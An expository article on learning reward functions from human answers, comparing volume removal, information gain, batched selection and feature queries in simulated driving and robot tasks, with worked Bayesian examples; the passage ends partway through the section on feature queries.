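# Query Format and Convergence Speed in Learning Reward Functions from Human Answers

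## How a reward function is learned from a person's answers

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods that let a robot learn what a person wants from their answers to questions. Usually, a program shows the person two *trajectories*, each a sequence of states and actions such as a few seconds of driving, and the person says which is better. From the answers, the program estimates the person's *reward function*, a rule that scores a trajectory by how well it matches what the person wants. The robot then plans the behaviour that scores highest. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied the method to simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, and much of the later work in robotics builds on theirs.

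An engineer could instead write the reward function by hand. For a car, that means listing everything that matters (progress, collisions, the law, fuel, passenger comfort, the effect on people outside) and deciding how much each item counts against the rest. Any outcome the designer forgets has no effect on the score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the hand-written rewards in 19 publications on self-driving and devised eight simple checks for them. Most of the rewards, and often all of them, failed the first three checks. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded a rule of thumb about how to drive rather than the outcome of driving well. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian room.

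One of those checks is whether the reward function ranks trajectories the way people do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes an 11-person study in which participants chose between candidate reward functions for a small test problem. Giving them a number that measured each candidate's agreement with a set of human preferences raised their rate of picking a good one by 41%. Preference-based learning goes further and builds the reward function from the preferences themselves.

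Another alternative is the *demonstration*, a trajectory the person produces to show the behaviour they want. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but few people can steer all seven joints of a robot arm at once. Drivers can only show a car how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven, as Sadigh (2017) points out in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) reports that people tend to want a more defensive car than they think they do. Rare situations are also hard to demonstrate, since nobody can stage a near-collision on a real road just to record what the driver does. Asking for a score out of ten avoids these problems, but people find it hard to put exact numbers on behaviour and easier to say which of two clips they prefer.

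### The reward as a weighted sum

No program can search through every conceivable way of scoring behaviour, so most of this work begins from a list of *features*: measurable aspects of a trajectory that may enter the reward, such as speed or distance to other cars. Each feature has a *weight*, a number saying how much, and in which direction, it counts. Write φ(s, a) for the list of feature values in one state with one action, Φ(ξ) for their sum over a whole trajectory ξ, and θ for the list of weights. The reward is then

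R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

and learning the reward function comes down to learning θ.

This linear form allows some flexibility because the engineer chooses how to define the features. A feature can decrease exponentially as the car moves away from the centre of its lane, or it can describe the whole trajectory, such as the lane in which the car ends up. However, a unit of one feature is always worth the same amount of another, whatever else is happening on the road. In *APReL*, which presents a software library that collects many of these methods, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh describe linearity as a common assumption that keeps the calculations tractable.

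A *query* is one question to the person, together with the trajectories that go with it, and its *query format* is the kind of answer it calls for. The plainest format is the *comparison query*, which asks which of two trajectories, A or B, the person prefers. Both trajectories start from the same situation, and any other car on the road makes the same moves in both, so the person is judging the behaviour of one car and nothing else. For the program the query boils down to a single list of numbers, the difference in features:

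ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_A) − Φ(ξ_B)

If θ·ΔΦ is positive, A has the higher reward for a person with weights θ.

### Noisy answers

People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, least of all when the two are close. They may be unsure, or they may be looking at something that is not on the list of features. The standard model therefore gives the answer "A" a probability rather than a certainty:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·ΔΦ))

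Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and roboticists often call it Boltzmann rationality. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person's answers follow their true reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β rises the curve steepens, and at infinity the person always chooses the trajectory with the higher reward. With β = 1, the probability of choosing A over B is 0.5 if their rewards are equal, 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 if it is higher by 3. If the query offers more than two trajectories, the probability of choosing any one of them is exp(βR) for that trajectory divided by the sum of exp(βR) over all of them.

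In this formula β and θ occur only as a product, so doubling every weight while halving β leaves every probability unchanged. No number of answers is therefore enough to distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful person with weak ones. Researchers avoid this problem by setting the scale in advance. Sadigh limits θ to a length of at most 1, and *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives its simulated users weight vectors of length exactly 1. With β and the length of θ both fixed, only the direction of θ has to be learned. The robot needs only the direction, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which trajectory scores highest.

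### Updating the belief

The program's *belief* is a probability distribution over possible weights. After an answer a to a query q, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a | θ, q)

The update multiplies the old probability of each θ by how likely the answer would be if θ were the true weights, then rescales the results so that the total is 1. This assumes that each answer depends only on the true weights and the current query, so the model doesn't account for a person getting tired or changing their mind halfway through.

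Suppose there are two features, speed and distance to the nearest car, and three possible weight vectors, all equally likely at the start: (1, 0), for someone who cares only about speed; (0, 1), for someone who cares only about distance; and (0.7, 0.7), for someone who values both equally. The program shows the person two trajectories, A and B. A is two units higher than B on speed and one unit lower on distance, so ΔΦ = (2, −1). The person answers "A". With β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

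| Candidate θ | Belief before | θ·ΔΦ | Likelihood of "A" | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.333 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.485 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.333 | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.368 |
| (0, 1) | 0.333 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.148 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.818. Because the starting beliefs were equal, dividing each likelihood by that total gives the last column, whose entries don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

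The answer has changed the belief only slightly, reducing the uncertainty from 1.58 bits to about 1.44. *APReL* stresses that a choice between two options can never yield more than one bit on average, and this one yielded 0.14. An answer from a more reliable person would have been more informative. With β = 5, the same answer leaves the three candidates at about 0.506, 0.491 and 0.003, a drop of 0.56 bits. The distance-only candidate is then almost ruled out, but the other two are nearly level because both favour A, and a near-perfect judge with either set of weights would have given the same answer.

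The weights for which A and B tie, θ·ΔΦ = 0, form a flat surface through the space of possible weights, and the person's answer indicates which side of it the true θ is probably on. A noise-free answer would rule out all the weights on the other side, while a noisy one only makes them less likely. Because (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) are on the same side, the program needs a different pair of trajectories to tell them apart, one whose surface passes between them.

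With four or more features and continuous weights, a table of candidates is no longer practical. Sadigh starts from a belief spread evenly over the unit ball and represents later beliefs by random samples. The sampling works well because the logarithm of the choice probability is a concave function of θ and sums of concave functions are also concave, so the belief never splits into separate peaks where the sampler could get stuck. Sadigh also replaces the choice formula with an approximation that takes less compute. After an answer of "A", the approximation is min(1, exp(θ·ΔΦ)), which equals 1 for all weights that agree with the answer and is lower for the rest. In the example above, it would give the first two candidates 0.42 each and the third 0.16, so it loses a little of the information in the answer.

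The same method works for queries other than comparisons. Basu and colleagues treat any answer, including the name of a feature, as an observation about θ. A new query format needs only its own formula for P(a | θ, q), and the update stays the same, so researchers can compare formats by counting answers. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) still use the linear reward, the noisy choice and the Bayesian update to teach a delivery robot which terrain to cross. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends the cycle of asking and updating to neural networks by keeping a belief over a low-dimensional subspace of the network's parameters.

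### The simulated driving task

Researchers have tested most of the methods on one small problem, usually called Driver, a two-dimensional simulation of a car on a road with one other vehicle. In Bıyık and colleagues' version, the car receives a steering and an acceleration command five times, each lasting ten time steps. Four features describe the resulting trajectory, and *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) had already used much the same four.

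| Feature | Quantity averaged over the trajectory | Weight of a careful driver |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre | positive |
| Speed | (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed | negative |
| Heading | cos α, where α is the angle between the car and the road | positive |
| Distance to the other car | exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical gaps | negative |

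The signs take some getting used to. The speed feature grows as the car departs from a target speed of 1, so a driver who wants to hold that speed has a negative weight on it. The last feature is large when the cars are close together, so caution is negative there too. (These are averages where the general formula has sums, but every trajectory lasts equally long, so the difference is a constant factor.)

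The feature list varies between studies. Sadigh adds a fifth feature for the edge of the road. Basu and colleagues use seven features, including a preference for the right-hand lane and a penalty for reversing. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, use up to ten, including measures of jerkiness and the car's final lane. More features mean more weights to learn, so the number of answers needed with one feature list does not carry over to another.

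A *simulated user* is a program that answers queries from known weights. The researcher picks a true weight vector θ* and hides it from the learner. For each query, the simulated user computes θ*·ΔΦ. An "oracle" always chooses the trajectory with the higher reward, while a noisy user chooses it with the probability given by the choice formula. Bıyık and colleagues draw 100 vectors at random from all directions. Basu and colleagues use 20 and run each noisy user 100 times with different random seeds.

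Simulated users cost little and never tire, and their true reward weights are known, which is not the case for any human participant. But many of them have unrealistic driving preferences. When weight vectors are drawn evenly from all directions, only one in sixteen has all four signs of the careful driver in the table, and half give a higher reward for being closer to the other car. This does little harm when two methods are compared on the same set of users. A more serious concern is that the simulated user usually follows the same formula that the learner assumes, often with the same β, so the learner is never tested on the kind of mistake its model leaves out. Basu and colleagues took some precautions, estimating β from a pilot study with real people and running further simulations in which the user was more or less reliable than the learner assumed.

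### Measuring how close the learner has come

*Convergence speed* is how quickly the learned reward approaches the true one as answers accumulate. To put a number on it, researchers need a measure of closeness, and several are in use. The most common is *weight alignment*, the cosine similarity between the learned weights θ̂ and the true ones:

alignment = θ̂·θ* / (|θ̂| |θ*|)

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The value is rightly independent of their lengths.

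Studies differ in what they use for θ̂. Sadigh averages the alignment over the whole belief. Wilde and colleagues average the weights first and then take the alignment, and Basu and colleagues use the single most probable weight vector. The choice can change the score considerably. If the true weights in the worked example are (1, 0), the belief after one answer has an alignment of 0.74 by Sadigh's method, 0.88 by the method of Wilde and colleagues, and a perfect 1 using the most probable vector, even though the program gives that vector a probability below one half. Basu and colleagues also report how much of the belief lies on weights whose dot product with the true weights exceeds 0.9, which for vectors of length 1 means within about 26 degrees of them.

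*Regret* looks at behaviour instead. Let ξ* be the best trajectory under the true weights and ξ̂ the one the robot would choose under the learned weights. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward:

regret = θ*·Φ(ξ*) − θ*·Φ(ξ̂)

*Relative reward* is the ratio of the same two quantities, θ*·Φ(ξ̂) / θ*·Φ(ξ*). A value of 1 is perfect, and the measure makes sense only if the best trajectory has a positive reward. Suppose a car can follow three trajectories, with (speed, distance) totals of (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3), and the true weights are again (1, 0). The best trajectory is the first, with a reward of 3. A learner with weights (0.7, 0.7) picks the second, for a regret of 1 and a relative reward of 0.67. A learner with weights (0.9, 0.4) picks the first and has zero regret, though its alignment is only 0.91. The two kinds of measure also have different starting values.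 In the ten-feature driving task of Wilde and colleagues, alignment was about 0 and relative reward about 0.5 before anyone had answered a query.

All of these measures require the true weights, so they work only with simulated users. For real people, Wilde and colleagues hold back ten of each person's answers and calculate the probability that the learned belief assigns to them. This probability is normally reported as a logarithm, where closer to zero is better. Assigning a probability of one half to each of ten two-way answers would score about −6.9. In other studies, people compare the trajectories that the learned rewards produce and say which they prefer. Researchers disagree about which measure to trust most.

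### Five views of what makes learning fast

Speed matters because people will answer far fewer questions than a simulation can. In Sadigh's simulations, the belief was close to the true weights after 200 answers. Sadigh asked each human participant for only ten, and used a ready-made starting belief to make up some of the difference. Basu and colleagues asked for 20 answers in each format. Researchers have taken five approaches to getting the most out of so few answers.

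Bıyık and colleagues use only plain comparisons and focus on choosing pairs that are informative and easy for a person to tell apart. Basu and colleagues add a *feature query*, which asks which feature was most responsible for the preference, because the reason for a choice gives more information about the weights than the choice alone. Wilde and colleagues consider yes-or-no answers wasteful, so they ask for the strength of the preference on a slider. Others similarly ask for a full ranking of several trajectories. The *APReL* library of Bıyık and colleagues supports using demonstrations to form a rough belief and comparisons to refine it. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, question the list of features itself, because no number of answers about weights can fix a reward function that lacks something the person cares about.

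## The case for simple comparisons, carefully chosen

People who favour simple comparisons argue that they are the easiest questions to answer and also the right ones to ask, as long as the program chooses each pair well. An optician, for example, can find a good prescription among millions by showing a patient a handful of lenses and asking only for "better" or "worse". Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, attribute this to the optician's knowledge of how prescriptions relate to one another, which lets the search skip almost every pair.

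The usual complaint about comparisons is that the answers reveal little. Basu and colleagues call them far less informative than demonstrations. Bıyık (2022) agrees in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, because a demonstration shows what the person would do at every time step, whereas a comparison yields one verdict on the whole trajectory. Bıyık's remedy is to keep the question simple and choose each pair for the expected information in the answer, since an answer the program could have predicted adds nothing.

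### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues score each possible pair by *volume removal*, which leaves out the final rescaling in Bayes' rule. Without that rescaling, an answer lowers the belief's total from 1 to the average probability of that answer, and the drop is the volume removed. For the pair in the worked example, where ΔΦ = (2, −1), the average probability of "A" across the three candidates is 0.606, so "A" would remove 0.394 of the belief and "B" would remove 0.606.

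The program cannot know in advance which answer it will get, so it goes by the worse case. Write p̄(a) for the probability of answer a, averaged over the belief. The program looks for the pair that maximises

min{1 − p̄(A), 1 − p̄(B)}

This can be at most one half, which happens when the two answers look equally likely.

Sadigh and colleagues build their pairs from scratch instead of picking them from a library of clips. A pair consists of a starting state, the moves of the other car, and two sequences of commands for the car being judged. These are all adjustable numbers, so a standard optimisation routine can change them until the score stops rising. The routine is constrained by the physics of the car, so every clip shows something the car could do. In the driving simulation, this method approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries actively and methods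 that did not synthesise them.

The method is *greedy*, meaning it picks the best next question without planning further ahead. Finding the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that does it in reasonable time except on small problems. The greedy shortcut works fairly well because of submodularity, a formal version of diminishing returns. A quantity is submodular if adding a question to a short list raises it by at least as much as adding the same question to a longer list that contains the short one. Volume removal has this property because earlier answers have already removed some of the volume that a later question would remove. As a result, a greedy program that asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. With the same number of questions, it removes at least 63% as much volume as the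 best strategy, and with three times as many, at least 95%.

### A flaw in the objective

Bıyık and colleagues found that the question with the highest possible score is a useless one. They use a slightly different version of the objective, which averages over the answers where Sadigh and colleagues take the worse case. If a query offers K trajectories, the expected volume removed is

Σ p̄(a) · (1 − p̄(a)) = 1 − Σ p̄(a)²

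where both sums run over the K possible answers. The probabilities p̄(a) add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to 1/K. So no query can remove more than 1 − 1/K. Now suppose the program shows the person K copies of the same trajectory. Whatever the person's weights, they pick each copy with probability 1/K, and the query reaches the maximum exactly. But the answer carries no information at all, because every θ predicts it equally well.

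The problem comes from leaving out the rescaling. When two clips are identical, any answer multiplies the whole belief by one half. This removes half the volume but leaves the belief's shape unchanged, so rescaling would restore the original belief. The omission also weakens the greedy guarantee, which concerns only volume. A program that always showed identical clips would learn nothing, even though it removed the maximum volume at every step.

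The proof depends on the choice formula. Sadigh updates the belief with a quicker approximation, min(1, exp(θ·ΔΦ)), under which two identical clips have a likelihood of 1 for every θ and remove no volume. Identical clips therefore maximise the objective only when a program puts the exact formula into it. Even then, Bıyık and colleagues point out, the search is non-convex, with many local peaks, and an optimiser usually gets stuck on one of them before it reaches the useless global maximum. They conclude that volume removal works well in practice because its optimisation is imperfect.

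Pairs of nearly identical options are the more common problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that picks up plates at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, with every speed equally likely to be the person's favourite. A program designed to halve the range may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect judge's answer would rule out half the speeds, but a real person cannot see the difference and has to guess. Asking about 2 and 8 would split the range at the same point, and most people could answer.

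### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace the objective with *information gain*, the expected drop in the program's uncertainty about the weights, measured in bits. The same quantity has a second form that is easier to compute and to interpret:

information gain = H(a | q) − E_θ[H(a | θ, q)]

H is entropy. For an answer with two options, it is 1 bit when the odds are even, 0.47 bits at nine to one, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The term H(a | q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the person's own uncertainty, which is the entropy of the answer when the weights θ are known, averaged over the robot's belief about θ. A good question is therefore hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer.

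The three candidates from the worked example, (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), show how the two objectives differ. All three are equally likely, and β = 1.

| ΔΦ | Chance of "A" for each candidate | Average | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical clips | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 0.88, 0.67, 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| (3, −3) | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

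Volume removal scores the identical clips the same as the pair (3, −3) and higher than (2, −1). Information gain ranks the identical clips last and (3, −3) first by a wide margin, because two of the three candidates would answer (3, −3) almost without error, even though the third, who values speed and distance equally, would find it a toss-up.

A program could instead choose the pair that minimizes the expected error in the weights. Researchers rarely do this because, as Canal, Massimino and colleagues explain in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019), the program would have to draw a fresh set of samples from the updated belief for every possible answer to every candidate pair. Information gain needs only one set per round. Low entropy is necessary for low error but doesn't guarantee it, since a belief can be narrow in most directions and still wide in one. Canal and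 colleagues also offer a simpler rule that has much the same effect. The program picks a pair for which both answers are equally likely and ΔΦ points along the direction where the belief is widest. Volume removal checks only the first condition, so it can pick a pair of identical clips. In simulations built on a real-world dataset, the simpler rule performed about as well as full information gain and better than random pairs.

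Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, and it has a greedy guarantee of the same form, but for information instead of volume. The proof assumes a finite set of queries and ignores sampling errors. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation on four tasks. Two were Driver and an abstract linear system with three controls. In the third, Tosser, a robot throws a capsule-shaped object towards baskets, and the features are the distance thrown, the height, the number of flips and the closeness to a basket. In the fourth, a Fetch robot (a mobile base with one arm) reaches for an object among obstacles. For each task, the program chose queries from 500,000 pairs generated from random actions. Information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones faster in all four tasks.

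The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under information gain, especially early on. Bıyık and colleagues think this explains much of the extra speed, since every belief update builds on the answers before it. The reduction was large compared with volume removal but only slight compared with random pairs, which are often easy to tell apart but lack relevance to what the program is still unsure about.

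In the studies with people, 15 participants worked with the Driver and Tosser simulations and 12 with a real Fetch robot. They first ranked the features in plain language, to help them stay consistent. Then they answered 30 comparisons, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, in random order and without labels. After each one they rated on a seven-point scale how easy the choice was. They found the information gain pairs easier on all three tasks, and in Driver and Tosser they reported that they couldn't tell the two options apart in significantly fewer of those pairs.

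At the end of those two tasks, each participant watched two trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned from one half of their answers. Participants significantly preferred the trajectory learned from the information gain questions. This is good evidence that the new objective works better than the old one with real people after only 15 answers. It is weaker evidence for careful selection in general, because no participant answered randomly chosen pairs for comparison.

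*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) notes that both objectives aim only to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. Some researchers instead choose pairs by possible regret. For neural rewards, one option is to choose pairs by the variance of the reward estimates.

### "About Equal", and when to stop asking

Some pairs are close however well the program chooses. Bıyık and colleagues therefore let the person answer "About Equal". Their model adds one number, δ, for the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

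P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ·ΔΦ))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + θ·ΔΦ))

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

The three probabilities add up to 1, and at δ = 0 the model becomes the ordinary choice formula with β = 1. With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a person who sees two equally good trajectories says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If A is better by 3, "About Equal" drops to 10%.

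The "About Equal" option reduced wrong answers on every task and sped up learning under both objectives. It also removes the flaw in volume removal, because the three answers to an identical pair are no longer equally likely. To check whether the benefit came only from avoiding forced guesses, Bıyık and colleagues reran the simulations and discarded every "About Equal" response. Learning slowed in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, so the response is informative in itself, because it places θ near the surface where the two trajectories have equal reward. Discarding the responses made little difference in the linear system. The option still helped when the program did not know δ and had to learn it along with the weights. These results all come from simulated users who follow the model exactly, since the human participants had only the two-way choice.

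The same framework gives a rule for when to stop. Let c(q) be the burden of asking question q, measured in the same units as information. It can represent the time an answer takes or the tedium of seeing another similar pair. The program picks the question with the highest information gain minus c(q), and stops when that difference is negative for every question. The proof again relies on diminishing returns. The information from any further series of questions cannot exceed the sum of what each question would give if asked now. So if every question's information gain is now less than its c(q), any series of questions would also give less information than its total c(q).

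In one test, the cost of a question was a constant, minus the largest feature difference in the pair, plus the next largest. This favours pairs that differ mainly in one respect, which may be easier to understand. In another test, every question had the same cost. In both, the rule stopped the simulated sessions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. To set the constant, however, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 other users and noted where their alignment levelled off. Nobody can observe the alignment of a real person, so a designer has to take the constant from simulations or decide how many bits of information justify a minute of someone's time.

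### Choosing questions in batches

Optimising every pair separately keeps people waiting. In the tests in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the program took 79 seconds to produce each question for Driver and 149 seconds for Tosser. The paper's solution was to choose ten pairs at once and update the belief only after the person had answered all ten. That cut the time to about five seconds a question for Driver and four for Tosser.

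Taking the ten pairs with the best individual scores works badly because they tend to be ten versions of the same question. The paper tests several ways of choosing a more varied ten from the best 200. One sorts the 200 into ten clusters of similar ΔΦ and takes the most central pair from each. A variant clusters only the pairs on the outer edge of the set, which lie further apart. The most successful method, successive elimination, repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the one with the lower score until ten are left.

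On the linear system, with noisy simulated users, choosing one pair at a time needed the fewest answers, followed by successive elimination, the clustering methods, the plain top ten and, last, random pairs. The order differed on some other tasks. One-at-a-time selection did poorly in Tosser and in a simulated moon landing, perhaps because its optimiser got stuck. The batch methods avoided this problem by choosing from 500,000 ready-made pairs. This also makes the comparison of timings a little unfair, because some of the time saved came from using ready-made pairs rather than from batching.

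Successive elimination always keeps the single best pair in a batch of ten, so the volume guarantee still holds. In the worst case, where the other nine pairs contribute nothing, it requires ten times as many questions. The loss of efficiency in the simulations was much smaller.

Ten people then answered 150 questions for Driver and Tosser, all chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving in a scenario where the speed was fixed and the program controlled only the steering. Tosser took about 100 to converge reasonably well. At the measured speeds, 70 Driver questions take about six minutes to compute in batches and an hour and a half one at a time. Most participants had similar driving preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of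 keeping up speed. The program's estimates of those two participants' weights remained less certain.

Seventy answers is a lot to ask of a person for only four features. A better selection method might have needed fewer, since the pairs were chosen by volume removal, the answers were noisy, and choosing pairs in batches lost some efficiency. But any method would have needed some minimum number, because each answer carries limited information.

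### The limit for every format

An answer with m possible values can carry at most log₂ m bits, and it reaches that limit only if all the values were equally likely beforehand and the person makes no errors. The limit is 1 bit for a comparison, log₂ K bits for choosing the best of K trajectories, and log₂(K!) bits for ranking all K. A ranking of four trajectories gives the results of six pairwise comparisons, but it carries at most 4.6 bits, because some of the six results follow from the others.

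To estimate how many questions are needed, suppose there are seven features and the program must estimate each weight to within about 0.1. Fixing the length of θ leaves six free numbers. If the signs are known, each number lies between 0 and 1 and has about ten distinguishable values, giving roughly a million combinations, or 20 bits.

| Query format | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for 20 bits |
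|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Comparison with "About Equal" | 3 | 1.6 | 13 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Choice plus one of seven features | 14 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 5 |

If the signs are also unknown, each of the seven signs adds one bit, and the minimum rises to 27 comparisons or 8 rich queries, which combine a choice with the name of a feature. By the same calculation, four features with unknown signs need 14 bits. The driving study used 70 answers, five times that number, but it evaluated the driving rather than the precision of the weights.

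A comparison can yield at most 1 bit, however the pair is chosen, and this is the main weakness of the case for simple comparisons. But real answers carry much less information than their format allows, largely because people make errors. If a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, a comparison is worth at most 0.53 bits, and the 20 comparisons become 38. At one error in four, it is worth 0.19 bits, and the 20 become more than 100. Choosing pairs that are easy to tell apart can therefore save more questions than switching to a format with a higher limit, if people answer that format carelessly. The richer formats also lose information when some of their answers are predictable. For example, if two trajectories differ mainly in speed, the program can guess which feature the person will name.

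### What theory says about choosing pairs

Mathematicians have studied how many comparisons it takes to locate a person's preferences, mostly using a model in which the person has an ideal point and prefers whichever item is closer to it. The geometry is much like that of weighted features, because each answer places the person on one side of a flat surface. Jamieson and Nowak note that their version of the model includes linear scores as a special case.

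"Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons" studies how many comparisons it takes to put n items in order. With no structure, n items have n! possible orders. If d features determine the order, only about n²ᵈ orders are possible, so the minimum number of comparisons is on the scale of 2d log₂ n. For 100 trajectories and four features, that is about 53 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The paper's algorithm introduces the items one by one and skips any comparison whose answer already follows from earlier ones. The average number of questions it needs is proportional to d log n, the same scale as the minimum. When some answers are wrong, and stay wrong however often the program repeats the question, a more cautious version finds an approximately correct order using a number of questions proportional to d log² n.

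Choosing pairs at random means asking about almost all of them to settle the order. With four features, Jamieson and Nowak's formula implies that a random half of the 4,950 pairs has only about a 6% chance of settling it, and that an even chance requires 84% of them. This test is stricter than a robot needs, because it requires the exact order of every item, including those that are nearly tied, while a robot needs only a good approximation of the weights.

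The penalty is smaller for approximations, but still large. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) considers a point inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions. It proves that guaranteeing an error below r takes at least (2/e) · d · R/r comparisons if they are fixed in advance, even if every answer is correct. Halving the error therefore doubles the minimum. For seven dimensions, a radius of 1 and an error of 0.1, the minimum is 52. Random comparisons exceed the minimum by only a logarithmic factor.

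A program that adapts to the answers can escape that doubling. Canal and colleagues prove that after n comparisons, chosen in any way at all, the mean squared error is at least

d · 2^(−2n/d) / (2πe)

for a point that could be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1. With seven dimensions and a typical error of 0.1, this gives at least 19 comparisons, close to the 20 from counting bits. Halving the error then costs at least seven more questions, one for each dimension, where a fixed list that began with 52 would need 52 more. The bound follows from the limit of 1 bit per answer. By the same argument, a format that delivered its full 3.8 bits could halve the error with two more questions instead of seven.

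## The case for also asking which feature mattered

A person who prefers one drive to another can usually say why, for example because the car kept its distance from a lorry. A plain comparison doesn't record that reason. Basu and colleagues therefore turn each comparison into a rich query by adding a feature query about the same pair. The extra question needs no new footage because the person has already watched both trajectories. With seven features, it raises the maximum information per answer to 3.8 bits.

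The case depends on people knowing more about their preferences than which option they like best. If they do, a program that asks only for choices uses many questions to learn what they could have told it directly.

### From sorting documents to teaching robots

The idea comes from text classification. Programs that sort news articles by topic normally learn from whole documents that people have labelled. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, also asked people which words and short phrases were relevant to the topic. A classifier with only a few labelled documents has little evidence about which words matter, so it spreads its weight over many words. People can often pick out the useful ones immediately. Participants found 65% of the 20 most predictive terms for a topic, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found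 38%. Participants took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a term and 14.3 seconds to label a document.

Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the count of every approved word by ten before training, which made the classifier rely more on those words. They then replayed the participants' judgements in simulations. The feature answers helped most at the start. For articles about Hurricane Mitch, seven labelled documents gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.04 without the feature answers and 0.60 with them. After about ten rounds, further feature questions added little because earlier ones had covered most of the relevant words. One participant often confused company earnings with acquisitions when labelling documents, but missed only six of the 20 useful terms for earnings.

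Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, brought feature queries to robots. A robot learning to pour can ask whether the bottle's starting height matters. If the person says no, the robot can try a much wider range of starting heights. But many of a robot's variables are hard to put into words, such as its hand's rotation around one axis of an external coordinate frame. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot could show the person which variable it means by moving back and forth along it while holding everything else still. They also recommend weighing how informative each question is against the time and effort it takes.

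A year later, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, studied what people ask when they are the learners. Twelve participants watched videos of four simple tasks and asked the experimenter questions before trying the tasks themselves. Of their questions, 82% were about features, such as whether it mattered how they gripped a block. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot three skills and answered its scripted questions. Thirteen thought the feature questions were the smartest, though ten found it easiest to say whether a whole movement was correct.

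The feature questions took 7.2 seconds to answer, compared with 3.3 for a verdict on a whole movement, but much of the difference came from a few participants who had not understood the question. The robot needed less time to ask about a feature, because it did not have to act out the entire movement, so asking and answering together took about 17 seconds for both kinds of question.

Those questions were about a task in general, but Basu and colleagues ask about one particular choice. The answer therefore depends on how much the person cares about each feature and how much the two trajectories differ in that feature.

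### How a feature answer changes the belief

The model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the gap in reward. If f is the feature they name, its probability is

P(f | θ, q) = exp(β_F |θ_f ΔΦ_f|) / Σ exp(β_F |θ_i ΔΦ_i|)

where the sum runs over all the features i. The quantity |θ_f ΔΦ_f| is the size of one feature's contribution. It is large only if the person cares about the feature and the trajectories differ in it. Feature answers have a rationality coefficient of their own, β_F, because a person may be better at choosing than at explaining the choice, or the reverse.

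For a rich query the answer a consists of a choice c and a feature f. Basu and colleagues multiply the two probabilities,

P(a | θ, q) = P(c | θ, q) · P(f | θ, q)

and put the result into the usual Bayesian update. The multiplication assumes that the choice and the feature are independent once the weights are known.

This example uses the three candidates from the background section and a pair with ΔΦ = (2, 1), so A is better on both speed and distance. Both coefficients are 1. The person answers "A" and then names speed as the feature that mattered.

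| Candidate θ | Likelihood of "A" | Likelihood of "speed" | Belief after "A" | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.352 | 0.495 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.891 | 0.668 | 0.356 | 0.380 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.292 | 0.125 |

The choice alone removes less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty, because all three candidates favour A. The two answers together remove about 0.18 bits, mostly by lowering the probability of the candidate based only on distance.

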